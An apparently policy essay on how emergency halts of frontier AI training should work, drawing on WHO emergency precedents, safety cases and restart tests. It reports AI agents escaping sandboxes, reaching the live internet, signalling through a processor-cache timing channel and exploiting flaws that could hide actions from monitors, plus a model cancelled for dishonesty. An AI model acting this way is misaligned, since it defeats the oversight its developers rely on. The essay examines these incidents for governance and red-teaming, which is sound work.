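In 2022 the committee split over mpox, a viral disease that had begun spreading in many countries where it was previously rare. In June, with about 3,000 reported cases in 47 countries, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries. According to the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. He declared an emergency two days later, and the WHO published the arguments on both sides. He ended the emergency in May 2023, on the committee's advice.

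On the 15-member AI council described earlier, six votes would have been enough to extend a halt for 72 hours but not for 30 days. It is hard to tell whether Tedros was right to overrule the majority. Cases had fallen a long way by the end of the year, but vaccination and changes in people's behaviour might have caused much of that fall without a declaration. The procedure did at least make the decision traceable to one person and let outsiders read the objections.

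WHO recommendations aren't binding, so governments could ignore a declaration they thought mistaken, but a halt order would be compulsory. That is a good reason to let one official overrule her advisers for three days but not for nine months.

Under the WHO's regulations, temporary recommendations cannot continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. Yet the WHO declared an emergency in May 2014 over polio and was still renewing its temporary recommendations more than ten years later. There are good medical reasons to eradicate polio, but the renewals show that a written limit may not hold if the body that renews the measure also interprets the limit. A court should therefore be able to enforce the expiry date of an AI halt.

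### Who has to prove what before a restart

A halt can expire automatically in some cases and require a developer to prove that it is safe to restart in others. If investigators have found no breach after 72 hours, the halt should lapse without the developer having to prove anything. If they have found one, the run that escaped should stay stopped until its developer shows why another attempt would be different. Other developers covered by a wider order should have to show only that they don't share the cause, and their halt should lapse unless the council renews it.

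*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, is stricter. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers would also pause related work and resume only once they reached certain safety thresholds. This is reasonable if the danger lies in a capability that all of them are about to reach, but harder to justify if the cause was a badly configured server at one company.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) makes the fullest proposal for what a developer should prove. It calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety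 cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea from deploying AI systems to developing them.

OpenAI's version covers how the company trains a model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. The detailed account in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes several checks on the argument:

- Somebody from another team writes a dissent report, looking for holes and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
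- The research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the run.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the claims are true.
- If a new problem undermines the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company has a plan ready to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is the best of these, because a team that wants to restart will write a persuasive case. The three vetoes are weaker than they look because the reviewers would read the same document and answer to the same chief executive. If each reviewer independently approved 30% of unsafe runs, all three would approve only 2.7% of them, but without that independence the figure would probably be much higher. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff to avoid relying on one level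 of management. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it, which would give reviewers many more warnings to learn from.

OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and admits that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Nobody can yet calculate what a model will do after another month of training the way an engineer can calculate how a steel vessel will behave under pressure.

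A useful restart test should therefore include experiments as well as arguments.

| What the developer should show | How it could show it |
|---|---|
| It knows how the agent got out | A reconstruction from logs that the agent couldn't alter |
| It knows why the agent tried | Experiments that remove parts of the training and see whether the behaviour disappears |
| The old route is closed, and new ones are hard to find | Red-teaming by people and agents who didn't build the defences |
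| Monitors would catch a repeat | Replaying the incident, plus new attacks that the monitor's builders haven't seen |
| Staff can stop the run | A drill on the same cluster |
| The model hasn't kept the lesson | Tests on the current weights, or a return to weights saved before the behaviour began |

Before redeploying a model that had misbehaved inside the company, OpenAI replayed a small set of the same situations with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and reviewers judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July, and the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. These tests are worthwhile, but they cover routes that are already known.

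For the October restart, OpenAI also searched for unknown routes by having teams of agents try to break out of its rebuilt research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents found a way to communicate by changing what was in a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. OpenAI fixed what they found, and concluded only that agents had found no route they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

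A second, independent team would help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered after the known ones are repaired. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with eight in common. A standard method for estimating animal populations puts the total at 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so perhaps one is left. If they had only three flaws in common, the estimate would be 40, with 21 still undiscovered. Two teams that use the same AI model will tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

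OpenAI's outside evidence was thinner than this. On 22 October, when training had been running for three weeks, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several vulnerabilities in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI had published its safety-case guidelines only three days before the restart, while it was still putting them into practice. An outside reviewer with the power to delay the restart could reasonably have asked for another week.

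To its credit, OpenAI did make the restart conditional. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" in which agents train on stored web pages with no access to the live internet. In August, OpenAI also took the sensible precaution of running smaller training jobs before starting its largest one. By November, it also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A regulator could also set restart conditions, allowing a run to continue with fewer tools, fewer agents or no internet while the developer gathers evidence.

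### Halts that last too long or end too soon

A halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its guardrails, thezvi reports. If a judge granted this and no suitable third party came forward, the order would have no obvious end. OpenAI's ban on internet access during training raises a milder version of this problem. The company will keep the ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it hasn't described those safeguards.

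Officials also have a personal reason to leave a halt in place. If they lift it and another agent escapes, everyone will know who made the decision, while the benefits lost when research doesn't happen are hard to see. A restart condition that no developer could meet, such as proof that a model will never misbehave, turns an emergency order into a ban. There are serious arguments for banning some training, but legislators should make that decision openly.

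Commercial pressure works the other way, and in 2026 it was the stronger force. The widest pause of the year lasted 11 days, and no outsider had the power to extend it. That doesn't prove OpenAI rushed, because it had been strengthening its systems since July, and the escape in September began with a known configuration error. The company also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model performed worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its assigned task. But it hoped to keep training from the same base model, so the cancellation didn't stop the underlying research.

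Competition makes a halt harder to sustain with each extra day. A developer that has been idle for two weeks can see what its rivals have released and may not know whether they would wait. Companies could agree to pause together, but they worry that competition law forbids such agreements. As thezvi points out, that worry largely disappears if they are complying with a law. A government order could therefore help even a company that already wanted to stop.

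Ending a halt too early is the greater danger in the first few days, because investigators need time and an extra day does little harm. If the halt lasts many months, the danger that it becomes permanent grows, especially if the order covers developers that did nothing wrong. The rules should therefore set a deadline for the reviewer as well as for the order. For example, the reviewer might have 14 days to accept a developer's safety case or list what is missing. If the reviewer doesn't answer, the case should go to a second reviewer for another seven days. The run should stay stopped in the meantime, because an automatic restart would reward a developer for submitting 10,000 pages that nobody could read in two weeks.
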